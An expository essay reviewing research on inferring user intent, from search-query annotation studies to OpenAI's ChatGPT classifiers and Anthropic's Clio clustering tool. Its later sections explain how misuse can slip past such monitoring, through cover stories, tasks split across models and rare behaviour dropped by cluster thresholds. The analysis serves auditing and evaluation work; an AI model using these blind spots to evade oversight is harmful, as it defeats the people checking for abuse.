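Researchers first compared readers' guesses about intent with the askers' own answers in web search, where knowing what a searcher wants helps a company rank results and place advertisements. A search query gives a reader less information than a message to an assistant, but these annotators had an easier question than an auditor does, because "intent" in this research mostly means the kind of result a person hoped to find, such as a picture or a particular website. That is closer to the person's task than to their purpose, so no annotator had to distinguish a worried father from a stalker.

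### Searchers and outsiders label the same queries

Most studies of search intent start from three categories that Andrei Broder proposed in 2002. A query is navigational if the person wants to reach a particular website, informational if they want to read about something, and transactional if they want to do something online, such as buy or download. The same query can belong to any of the three. Yu, Limock and Dietze (2022) note in *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* that people might type "Elbphilharmonie", the name of a concert hall, to buy tickets, open the hall's website or learn about the place.

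Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". Researchers continued to infer intent from queries, and those who checked their labels usually had two outsiders label the same queries.

Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, asked the searchers as well. Eleven academics and PhD students installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google searches. From time to time they filled in a form about the queries they had typed in the past 48 hours, and between them they labelled 605. Four of the researchers then filled in the same form for these queries, with at least two of them labelling each one. The table gives the average kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, for each question on the form:

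| What the form asked about the query | Annotators with one another | Annotators with searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it concern a specific place? | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| What is its topic? (17 categories) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Does it concern a specific moment in time? | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Should the result be text, an image, a video or a map? | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Is it informational, navigational or transactional? | 0.29 | 0.09 |
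| Does the searcher want one fact or general information? | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| How much does it matter that the source is trustworthy? | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Annotators did fairly well on topic and place. They did worst on what the searcher had in mind, such as whether one fact would be enough. The row on time is the most worrying for an auditor. Annotators agreed with one another moderately well on the time label, so researchers without the searchers' answers would have considered it usable, but their agreement with the searchers was only slightly above chance.

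The words of a query seldom showed why the searcher asked. Searchers marked 90 queries as depending strongly on time, but only two of these included a word related to time. They wanted images for 33 queries, including "photosynthesis", but none of these contained "image" or "picture". The annotators presumably all relied on the same visible clues, which often had little to do with what the searcher needed.

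Some of the low figures may exaggerate the problem. Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues (2012) report in *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* that the searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as informational, and a label that common can lower kappa by itself. But other features of the experiment made the annotators' task easier. The searchers were colleagues of the researchers, who would have found it easier to guess a fellow academic's intent than a stranger's. The searchers could also leave out queries they preferred not to share, and people are most likely to leave out the embarrassing or incriminating ones.

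### When searchers label their own queries badly

*Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) used a much larger sample, 49,919 queries from the German search portal T-Online. Two crowd workers labeled each query as navigational, transactional, commercial or local. They could choose several labels, and a query that got none counted as informational. At least one worker marked 39% of the queries as transactional, but both did so for only 11%. For navigational queries the figures were 42% and 27%. These percentages correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.25 for transactional queries and 0.67 for navigational ones.

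The researchers also knew what people had clicked on. They reasoned that someone who wants a particular website will usually click the first result, and the data supported this. Among queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, both workers had chosen "navigational" for 81%, and neither had for less than 5%. Clicks on advertisements were a weaker sign of commercial intent. Among queries where advertisements received at least 60% of clicks, both workers had called only 52% commercial. The workers never saw the clicks, so the clicks are separate evidence of intent. But they only show what someone chose from a page of results, and a person may click the first result simply because it is first.

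In the last part of the study, T-Online asked people who had just typed one of the sampled queries what they were looking for, and 549 answered. Their answers matched the crowd workers' labels exactly for only 11% of queries. The workers had labeled 68% to 80% of these queries navigational, but only 35% of the searchers said they wanted a particular website they already knew. Searchers and workers agreed 45% of the time on whether a query was navigational. Random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 40% of the time.

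Lewandowski and colleagues doubted the searchers' answers as well as the crowd workers'. Some searchers had typed an address such as "facebook.com" and then said that they had no specific website in mind. Others seemed to be describing how they search in general. Part of the problem was the questionnaire, which counted people as having a transactional intent if they wanted a website where they could begin or continue a search. This may explain why 78% of searchers fell into that category. The questionnaire also let people choose "local" only if they had said they wanted a product or service.

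When the researchers dropped every answer that conflicted with the apparent meaning of the query, 260 of the 549 remained. Among these, 56% of searchers and 63% of workers chose "navigational", a much smaller gap than before. But this check was bound to narrow the gap, because it kept only the searchers whose answers matched what an outsider would guess from the words. Someone who types "eBay" to read about the company's share price has no commercial intent in the study's sense, but the researchers would have dropped that person's honest answer.

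People who typed the same query also disagreed about its type in most cases, although only 75 queries in the survey came from more than one person. Some of them must have misread the questions. Others probably did want different things, and no annotator could choose a single label that is right for all of them.

### Reading about the asker, and imagining one

Annotators agree more when they have a description of the situation. In *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines*, Xie, He and colleagues (2017) asked people on the Chinese platform WeChat to describe their latest image search, including the time, the place and their reason for it, and got 211 usable answers. Three annotators then sorted the searches by whether the person wanted to learn something, find an image to download and use, or pass the time, with a kappa of 0.673. The same annotators also sorted 475 sessions from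 the logs of Sogou, a commercial search engine, where they saw only the queries and their kappa was 0.375.

The annotators also put 66% of the described searches under finding an image to use, but only 39% of the logged ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that annotators cannot fully capture intent from queries alone. That is probably right, but the WeChat participants and the Sogou users were different people, and someone asked to recall a search may well pick one that had a clear purpose. A better test would show annotators the same searches with and without the description. The higher kappa also shows only that annotators agreed with each other more often. Their accuracy is unknown because the participants never chose a category themselves.

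In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues knew the searchers' intent because they had assigned it. They gave 35 students the same 12 tasks, four for each intent, and trained a classifier to predict intent from how long the students spent on the page and how they moved the mouse before scrolling. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its labels are correct, was 0.45 out of 1. A baseline that always gave the most common answer scored 0.28. Behaviour therefore helps predict intent, but not well enough to trust the label on any one search.

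Without a description, annotators have to imagine who asked and what they wanted. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, using 43 Bing queries. Annotators had graded how relevant passages were to each query in 2019, and other researchers have since used those grades to compare search systems. For the new study, eight academics who specialise in search graded the passages again, with two academics to each query, and wrote down what they thought the person had wanted. Across the four pairs, agreement (kappa) between the old and new grades ranged from 0.17 to 0.28.

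Two annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06) on which passages to accept for "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder. One imagined someone who wanted to know how cerebral palsy would affect their brother or sister in the future. The other imagined someone in a medical setting who knew all the terms and needed only the connection between them. The second annotator rejected nearly every passage, while the first accepted many more. Both readings are reasonable, and the query gives no reason to prefer either.

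Annotators sometimes disagreed even when they imagined the same kind of asker. On "is cdg airport in main paris", kappa was just 0.08, although both annotators had pictured someone who wanted to know how far the airport is from the city. They disagreed about whether a passage that only mentioned the airport's location was partly relevant. For three queries, Parry and colleagues then gave annotators a fixed description of what the searcher wanted. Agreement was still much lower on the hardest query than on the other two, and the team concluded that ambiguous wording caused more disagreement than anything else.

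Despite this low agreement, the new grades ranked the search systems in almost the same order as the old ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. An auditor who wants to know which of two assistants does better may therefore be able to use labels that are too unreliable for judging single conversations, provided that the errors affect both assistants about equally. That condition does not always hold. Several systems built on large language models fell in the ranking when Parry and colleagues used the new grades.

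### How OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages

Chatterji and colleagues applied this kind of labelling to ChatGPT use. Their study covers 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025). They used GPT-5 to label each message by whether it was part of the user's work, which of 24 topics it concerned, which work activity it resembled, how satisfied the user seemed, and whether the user was asking, doing or expressing.

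David Deming, who co-wrote the study, explains these last categories in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane…* (2025). Users are "asking" when they want information or help with a decision, and "doing" when they want finished text or code they can use elsewhere. "Expressing" covers messages with little or no economic content. In July 2025, asking made up 52% of messages, whereas a year earlier asking and doing had been about equally common.

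The researchers had GPT-5 label one message at a time and let it see up to ten earlier ones. This was a compromise, because single messages often make no sense alone, but many people keep one long conversation with ChatGPT and jump between subjects. GPT-5 had no information about the user's job or education, which Deming thinks would probably have improved its guesses. He calls classifying messages an art rather than a science, partly because "you rarely see the full context behind a user query".

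The researchers ran the classifiers on ChatGPT messages automatically to protect privacy, so they used WildChat for their small check against human annotators. The annotators often disagreed with one another, even about topic, and the results of the check may not carry over to ordinary ChatGPT users.

Thoughtful Technologist gives examples of arguable labels. The classifier put "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" under asking, though the user probably wanted a better email. It put "helm set env variable during installation" under doing, though a programmer might type the same words to look up a command. In another test, a conversation otherwise entirely about work ended with a casual remark, which the classifier marked as unrelated to work. That label is defensible for the single message but misleading about what the person was using ChatGPT for.

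*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) used the same three categories and tested its classifier on 194 hand-labelled conversations. The classifier did reasonably well on asking and doing, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.77. It found 78% of the conversations that annotators had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of those it put in that category belonged there, so it counted more than twice as many as the annotators did. Many of the errors were conversations in which users revealed something about themselves while asking for help, and so fitted two categories. The real error rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases before scoring.

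The choice of categories also affects which trends a company reports. Deming notes that the share of "doing" messages fell at OpenAI while Anthropic reported a rise in conversations where users hand over a whole task to Claude. Both findings could be true, because the companies used different prompts and Anthropic counted only messages it could match to a job task.

### Some labels are easier than others

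Other recent studies of assistants have measured how far people agree on labels of various kinds. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) had two people sort 100 requests for advice by topic. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people decided whether users' messages were collaborative or just gave orders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) tested 28 labels on 560 messages, including labels for suicidal and violent thoughts. And for *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two researchers read 300 WildChat conversations and judged whether each user's task had been completed. All four also compared a model's labels with the human ones:

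| Study | What the label describes | Kappa, people with one another | Kappa, model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | Topic, 7 categories | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | Topic, 25 categories | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | 28 features of a message | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Collaborative or directive | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task |
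| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Task completed, partly completed or not completed | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |

As with search queries, readers agree most about topics. They agree least about whether a task was completed, which depends on what the user was trying to achieve. Two people reading a conversation about a cover letter can easily agree that it concerns job applications, but to agree on whether the user got what they needed, they would have to know whether the letter was for a real application or for practice.

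*Adopt ≠ Adapt* examined what its model had learned. Apart from simple errors, the model mostly responded to how concrete the task was, and so to whether anyone could complete it at all. A conversation that consists of "Hi", for example, has no task to complete. The label measured something real, but its name was misleading.

Raw agreement in their study also depended heavily on the mix of conversations. One of the two annotators agreed with the model on 39% of the test sample, which contained equal numbers of each label. Some labels are much more common than others in the full collection, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the same annotator would agree with the model 81% of the time. An audit that published only the 81% figure would make the classifier seem far better than it is at finding the tasks that went wrong.

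An average over many labels can also hide a weak one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports respectable kappas, but when two of the researchers re-read every message the model had flagged for violent thoughts, they upheld 82 of the 133 flags. For suicidal thoughts, they upheld 69 of 81.

### Few studies ask the users of assistants

Few published studies compare a model's label with the goal a chatbot user had in mind. Most validation work on assistants compares the model's labels with those of annotators who never met the user.

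*OnGoal* (2025), one exception, describes a chat interface that lists the goals a model has inferred from the user's messages and marks whether each reply addresses them. Users rated the model's accuracy at inferring and combining their goals at 4, with an interval from 3 to 5, and its accuracy at judging whether replies met those goals at 2.9. The first rating is encouraging, but the users could see the list as they chatted and had good reason to make their goals clear. The second suggests that an AI judge used to look for failures may know a user's goal and still misjudge whether a reply satisfied it.

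*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether language models can work out a person's hidden goals from a plan written for a robot. In one experiment, the models could ask questions first. Mistral asked about six on average, Qwen four and Gemma two. The researchers knew the true goals, so they could check the models' inferences against them, which almost nobody working with chat logs can do. But another language model, DeepSeek, played the person. It was given the goals and told to answer from them. A real user may not know exactly what they want, and one planning something harmful has good reason to lie.

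For harmful requests, assigning goals to volunteers may be the only practical option, because a stalker is unlikely to tell a researcher the truth. An experimenter could have volunteers ask an assistant for help reading somebody's messages, give half of them an innocent reason and half a malicious one, and see whether annotators can tell the two groups' queries apart. Whether the result applies to real stalkers would depend on whether volunteers write like them, since real stalkers have more practice and more to lose.

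### Do longer conversations reveal more?

Someone who defends reading intent from chat logs could accept all the evidence about search queries and reply that conversations are much longer. Over twenty messages, a user will often mention a deadline, a child or a boss, and these details should help a reader infer why the user asked.

Some people type many queries in one sitting, so the search data allow a partial test of whether seeing more queries helps a reader judge intent. In the image-search sessions that Xie and colleagues studied, kappa did not rise steadily with the number of queries. It was 0.42 for sessions with a single query, 0.31 for two, 0.46 for four, 0.24 for five and 0.41 for more than five. The groups are small, with only about 33 sessions of five queries, so noise could hide a modest improvement, but a large one would probably have shown.

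Yu and colleagues used longer records called search missions, which group all the queries that one person typed in pursuit of one need, even over several days. The average mission had 6.5 queries. Two annotators each read the full logs of 1,378 missions, including the pages the person had opened, and either assigned each mission to one of Broder's three categories or marked it as ambiguous. They chose the same category for 913 missions (66%) and agreed that another 65 were ambiguous. Their kappa across all four options works out at about 0.58.

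Agreement was higher than in Verberne's experiment, where kappa for the same three categories was 0.29, so the extra material may well have helped. The annotators still disagreed on the category for a third of the missions. In 132 cases, one annotator thought the person wanted to learn something and the other thought they wanted to buy, book or download something.

Yu and colleagues also found that a classifier did better with whole missions than with the shorter sessions that made them up. Its best accuracy was 9 percentage points higher with missions when the categories kept their natural proportions, but only about 1 point higher when the researchers trained it on equal numbers from each category. They measured accuracy against labels that two annotators had agreed on, so the results cannot show whether longer logs helped the classifier identify what the searchers wanted.

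The researchers who judged task completion in assistant conversations read entire conversations and still reached a kappa of only 0.25, so length alone clearly didn't produce strong agreement. A description that included the person's reason for searching helped Xie's annotators, and a long conversation will help in the same way if it contains such a reason.

A stated reason may be a lie, though. Further messages could expose it, as when a user who has mentioned a daughter's phone later asks where her new boyfriend lives and whether she has changed her locks. They could also make the lie more convincing, since a careful liar can invent details such as the daughter's age and school or a worried spouse. None of these experiments was designed to include people who were hiding their purpose, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often longer conversations would expose such people.

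### Why agreement with annotators does not prove accuracy

Companies usually defend an automatic label by showing that it agrees with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* calls the level of agreement among annotators a ceiling. This ceiling applies only to agreement, so the model's labels could be better or worse than the human ones as a guide to what users wanted.

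Lewandowski and colleagues raised this problem when they asked how far anyone could trust a classifier that matches, say, 80% of human judgements if those judgements are themselves unreliable. Suppose that a label has two values, annotators are right about 60% of queries, and the model agrees with them on 80%. If the annotators are wrong on every query where they and the model differ, the model is right 80% of the time. If the annotators are right on all of those queries, the model is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. If the annotators are right about 95% of queries, the same 80% agreement puts the model's accuracy between 75% and 85%. The agreement figure therefore means little until someone has checked the annotators' judgements against what the askers intended.

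In Verberne's experiment, a model that perfectly copied one annotator's judgments of whether a query depended on time would have had a kappa of 1 with that annotator but only around 0.14 with the searchers.

Low agreement does not prove that a model is wrong, either. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, agreement between the model and one annotator was slightly higher than agreement between the two annotators, but agreement between the model and the other annotator was much lower. We can't tell which of the three was most accurate, because the users never reported whether they had finished their tasks.

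Researchers often make their scores look better by removing the cases on which annotators disagree. Yu and colleagues discarded 465 of their 1,378 missions before testing their classifier, so its 69% accuracy applies only to the rest. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but an auditor also has to deal with the conversations that divided the annotators. Verberne and colleagues recommend using searchers' own labels as test data where possible. The T-Online survey shows that those labels need checking too, preferably by asking the searcher a second question. Checking them against the words of the query would again rely on an outsider's guess.

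## How clustering tools summarise conversations that nobody reads

Reading 100,000 conversations at one minute each would take an annotator about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and providers receive millions of messages a day. Staff reading them would also see a great deal of private and distressing material. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio for these reasons. In Clio, Claude reads the conversations, software groups them, and Claude describes each group. Analysts normally see only the descriptions and counts.

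Clustering tools let auditors cover more conversations than they could read, but the tools also put several layers of summary between the auditor and the user's words. Some evidence about why people asked is lost at almost every layer.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Analysts can sample whole conversations, which counts each one equally, or sample single replies and then look up the conversations they came from, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. Tamkin and colleagues used the first method to measure what people use Claude for and the second to compare languages. Analysts can also screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation relates to US politics.

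Suppose the sample includes a conversation in which a man writes that a stranger called Martin has been messaging his daughter, and that he wants to read the messages on her phone. Claude explains parental controls. Several messages later, the man asks how to find out where her new boyfriend lives, and then whether a locksmith would want proof of address before opening a door. Someone who read the whole conversation might suspect that the "daughter" is a former girlfriend.

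Claude first answers a set of questions about the conversation, called facets. Software can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, without Claude. Others are multiple-choice questions, ratings on a scale or open questions. For open questions, Anthropic instructs Claude to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. One facet asks for the user's overall request, which Claude gives by completing the sentence "The user's overall request for the assistant is to".

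Claude might finish this sentence with "explain how to monitor messages on a child's phone". That is a fair summary of the request, but it already leaves out most of the evidence about the man's purpose. It doesn't mention the boyfriend or the locksmith, and it treats the man's claim that the phone belongs to a child like a fact.

Claude might also have picked out the locksmith. Tamkin and colleagues compared summaries with the original conversations and found one main fault: summaries of long conversations sometimes omitted some of the user's requests, though Claude usually kept the more harmful ones. The summary would then describe getting into somebody's home without mentioning a daughter. The conversation is suspicious because it combines the two, and a two-sentence summary can easily leave one out.

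A researcher could add a facet for why the user wants the information. Claude would then either repeat the man's story or guess, and an analyst who saw only the resulting cluster could not tell which.

Software next turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding model that Clio used in 2024 produces 768 numbers per answer. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, with similar sentences close together. "Monitor a child's phone" will be near "read a teenager's texts", although the two share hardly any words, and far from "repair a dishwasher". It will probably be fairly near "read a girlfriend's texts" too. The embedding comes only from Claude's answer, so a detail that Claude left out cannot affect the conversation's position on the map.

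A method called k-means then divides the embeddings into *k* clusters, where *k* is a number that the analyst chooses. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖² (the inner sum covers every x in cluster j)

Here x is the embedding of one answer, μⱼ is the average of the embeddings in cluster j, and ‖x − μⱼ‖ is the distance between them. The software starts with *k* centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

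The clusters can depend on the provisional centres chosen at the start. Suppose each embedding were a single number and five conversations sat at 1, 2, 5.5, 9 and 10. With two clusters, the middle conversation can join either pair, because the total squared distance to the cluster centres is about 11.7 either way. The provisional centres determine which pair it joins. Real conversations include many such in-between cases, since Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation blend into one another and do not form separate clumps. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they would help people estimate how much coordinated abuse they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

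A clustering tool would probably group the man's conversation with a few hundred others about getting into phones. Some of those users would be parents, some would be jealous partners, and some would be locked out of their own devices.

Clio then drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations. This protects people with unusual requests, but it also hides rare misuse. If only six people in the sample had asked about both a phone and a locksmith, the analyst would never see a cluster of those six. Anthropic's enforcement staff can run Clio without these minimums. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

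For each remaining cluster, Claude writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description. It reads a random sample of 50 answers from the cluster, along with the 50 answers from other clusters that are closest to its centre, so that the description shows what sets the cluster apart. In a cluster of 400, the man's answer has a one-in-eight chance of being in the sample. Claude might name the cluster "Explain how to access messages on another person's phone".

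Claude also rates each cluster's name and description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that reveal too much. Attacks such as the one in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) test how well this protects people.

A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them under broader headings. The software first sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude suggests headings for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to its best heading and then renames the headings to suit what they contain. With *L* levels in all, the number of clusters shrinks from one level to the next by a constant ratio:

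ratio = (number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1/(*L* − 1))

If there are three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 headings at the top, the ratio of each level to the one below is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one-tenth, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. The man's conversation might end up under "Help with phones and consumer electronics".

A real example in Tamkin and colleagues' paper shows the same loss. A WildChat user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' complaints against England that ended with "(1 Point)", which suggests it came from a graded test. Claude summarised the conversation as a request for answers to multiple-choice history questions and left out the "(1 Point)". The lowest cluster covers people who want to "answer or create" such questions, so it groups students with teachers. At the top level, the conversation is classed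 as help with academic writing, research and educational content. An auditor who wanted to know how many students cheat with the assistant would need the sign of a graded test that was lost in the first step.

Tamkin and colleagues divide Clio's limitations into operational ones, which better models or prompts might reduce, and fundamental ones, which come with the design. They class "Inability to fully capture intent" as fundamental. They write that Clio can infer topics but "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request". It may miss misuse when users misrepresent their purpose or split a task across requests to several models.

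### What the accuracy figures cover

Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, comes from a test on synthetic conversations. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subtopics and write conversations about them in 15 languages. This produced 19,476 conversations with known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

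They repeated the test with 19,488 synthetic conversations on 18 harmful topics, and also checked parts of the pipeline by hand on real conversations. Half of that second set came from ordinary traffic and about half from conversations that Anthropic's safety software had flagged:

| What the researchers checked | Ordinary conversations | Harmful or flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clio recovers the known topic (synthetic) | 94% | 84% |
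| The summary of a conversation is accurate (100 of each) | 93% | 98% |
| The title of a cluster is accurate | 99% | 96% |
| The title of a broader heading is accurate | 95% | 99% |

Overlapping topics partly explain the drop to 84%. For example, a conversation about a fringe health theory could belong under conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Claude also tended to avoid writing some of the harmful material, which made the test conversations worse. The manual checks on summaries used small samples, so with 93 of 100 summaries correct, the true rate could be from about 86% to 97%.

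The synthetic test was also easier than a normal run. Clio was given the 20 correct headings, which it usually has to generate itself. When it generated its own, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The same family of models wrote and sorted the test conversations, each written around a single subtopic. Real conversations are less focused, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics.

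Claude wrote the synthetic conversations used to test Clio, each to fit a topic. They had no users, so even a perfect score would show only that Clio can recover a topic, not that it can recover a user's purpose.

Tamkin and colleagues tested one judgement other than topic. People and Claude rated how concerning 200 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. But safety software had already flagged half of these conversations, which widened the spread of scores and made a high correlation easier to reach than in ordinary traffic. A convincing cover story could also have fooled both Claude and the human raters.

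Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) states that the published accuracy numbers apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation, such as those that would produce a cluster about coding questions. The 2024 paper did not validate facets that judge Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, and Anthropic says that nobody should cite the numbers in support of them. An auditor would use those facets to look for failures, so a cluster called "Claude gives overconfident answers" would not have that published evidence behind it.

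Other labels can be checked if there is a relevant record outside the conversation text. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify the goal of each session, and compared the labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This is better evidence than agreement between two readers, because the records don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the conversation. But they only show whether code was changed, not what the program was for.

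Clio is cheap enough to run often. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 with the Claude models and prices of 2024. Extracting the facet accounts for $45.00 of this, describing clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for $0.06. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens and a single short answer about each. If Claude had to reread the conversations for every additional facet, a study with ten facets would cost nearly ten times as much, but still far less than paying people to read them.

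### How to read a cluster

In the same appendix, Anthropic published guidance on interpreting clusters for the outside researchers who used Clio in 2026. Much of it concerns questions that force Claude to give an answer even when the conversation doesn't support one. In Anthropic's example, a facet covers every user's attitude to running, and Claude might infer that a user who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because people read sitting down.

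An auditor who asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation will have the same problem. If Claude made a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 conversations, the question will still produce 1,000 criticisms, which k-means will sort into groups with names like "Failed to mention alternatives". Anthropic says that a facet of this kind overstates how often and how badly things go wrong, and strongly advises against using it to draw conclusions about harm.

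It recommends either giving Claude an explicit option such as "nothing notable" or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering them. Both help, but when serious mistakes are this rare, a classifier can easily produce more false flags than true ones. Claude should therefore also be able to answer "nothing notable" at the next step.

Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are. Anthropic instructs Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith, but its prompts for building the hierarchy add that clusters which clearly describe harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred". Anthropic did this so that vague labels would not hide real harms, but as a result Clio presents some harmless conversations as concerning. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to describe possible harms, and this tendency can grow when it summarises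 its own summaries. For example, it describes agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

A cluster's name can therefore sound worse than a typical conversation in it. In the 2024 review of 5,904 assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong to their cluster. The review checked topics, so it provides little evidence about whether a word like "sycophancy" fairly described the other 97%.

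Cluster sizes are a poor measure of prevalence. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, partly because Claude words its answers differently each time. Suppose one run puts 3,000 conversations under "Write cover letters", while the next splits them into 1,800 under "Write cover letters" and 1,200 under "Revise job applications". Someone comparing the two might report that requests for cover letters had fallen by 40%, although the conversations are identical. Small topics can also end up sharing a cluster, and Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release separately, so a single description may cover largely unrelated activities.

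Conversations about several topics are another source of error. If a user asks for a recipe and then for help with a threatening letter, the tool counts the conversation under only one of those topics.

Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is. Researchers can then cluster the conversations in each category to see what it contains. This is sound advice because fixed categories keep the same meaning from one run to the next. But the classifier's count still needs correcting for its sensitivity and specificity, and outside researchers can't measure either on conversations they aren't allowed to read.

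### Three outside groups try the tool

Anthropic wrote this guidance for researchers in a pilot that began in February 2026. They came from Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted to cope with an unfinished programme. It kept the right to review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential business information and information that could help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say over what they published.

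The Stanford group asked what work people bring to Claude, how much of it they direct themselves and where the collaboration breaks down. The Oxford group asked how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. Each received results from its own sample of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. METR asked how much time coding agents save. Its sample was about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The sampling period included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare use before and after. The samples again left out business customers.

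Each group wrote its own facets, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form that Clio could run. The groups tried the facets on WildChat and revised them, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic then ran Clio on the Claude conversations, and its staff read every cluster description before passing on the results.

Anthropic withheld or edited a small part of the results. For Stanford, this affected 1.9% of the clusters from open-ended questions, covering 4.28% of conversations. The shares for Oxford and METR were also below 5%. Anthropic says it left in most descriptions of misuse and redacted only those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. A researcher who wanted to count misuse would therefore lack some of the most relevant clusters.

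In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested their questions against human judgement. For each facet, they labelled 10 randomly chosen WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. Agreement was 56% at first, and they sharpened the definitions until it reached 100%.

This was a good way to find badly worded questions, but the final figure is weak evidence of accuracy. A facet that is right only 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts. The researchers had also adjusted the wording to fit these ten conversations, so a perfect score on them is even weaker evidence of accuracy on new ones.

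They then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers varied. They measured this with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log *K*

where pᵢ is the share of conversations with label i and *K* is the number of possible labels. The result is 1 if all labels are equally common and 0 if every conversation gets the same one. A facet on how serious the consequences of a task could be scored 0.75, and one on how users treat Claude's output scored 0.80. This shows that Claude was not giving the same answer every time. It doesn't show that the answers were right, since labels chosen by rolling a die would score close to 1.

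Shao and colleagues followed the advice about forced answers in much of their design. Their question about consequences had a "not applicable" option, which Claude chose for 34% of conversations. Of the rest, 56% involved tasks that affect other people, are hard to undo or carry serious risks. Anthropic's summary of the pilot reports this as over half of Claude conversations, but it is about 37% of all conversations. A "not applicable" option makes the labels more believable, but readers have to check which conversations a percentage refers to.

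Small differences in wording can greatly change how a tool sorts conversations. The Stanford facet on politeness put 81.5% of conversations under "blunt" and 11.6% under "neutral". It defines blunt users as those who make bare requests without softening them or acknowledging Claude's output, and neutral users as matter-of-fact people who leave out the usual polite phrases. Someone who types "Explain photosynthesis" fits both definitions. A slightly different prompt could probably have moved much of the 81.5% to "neutral", even if people had behaved exactly the same way.

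Some of the labels also depend on information that a log does not contain. To label a conversation an "equal partnership", Claude has to judge that the person and the AI did better together than either would have done alone, but the log only records what they did together. The label for direct use of Claude's output covers people who appear to copy it without further questions or changes, but someone who gave up and closed the window could look much the same. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that users may edit the output after the conversation ends.

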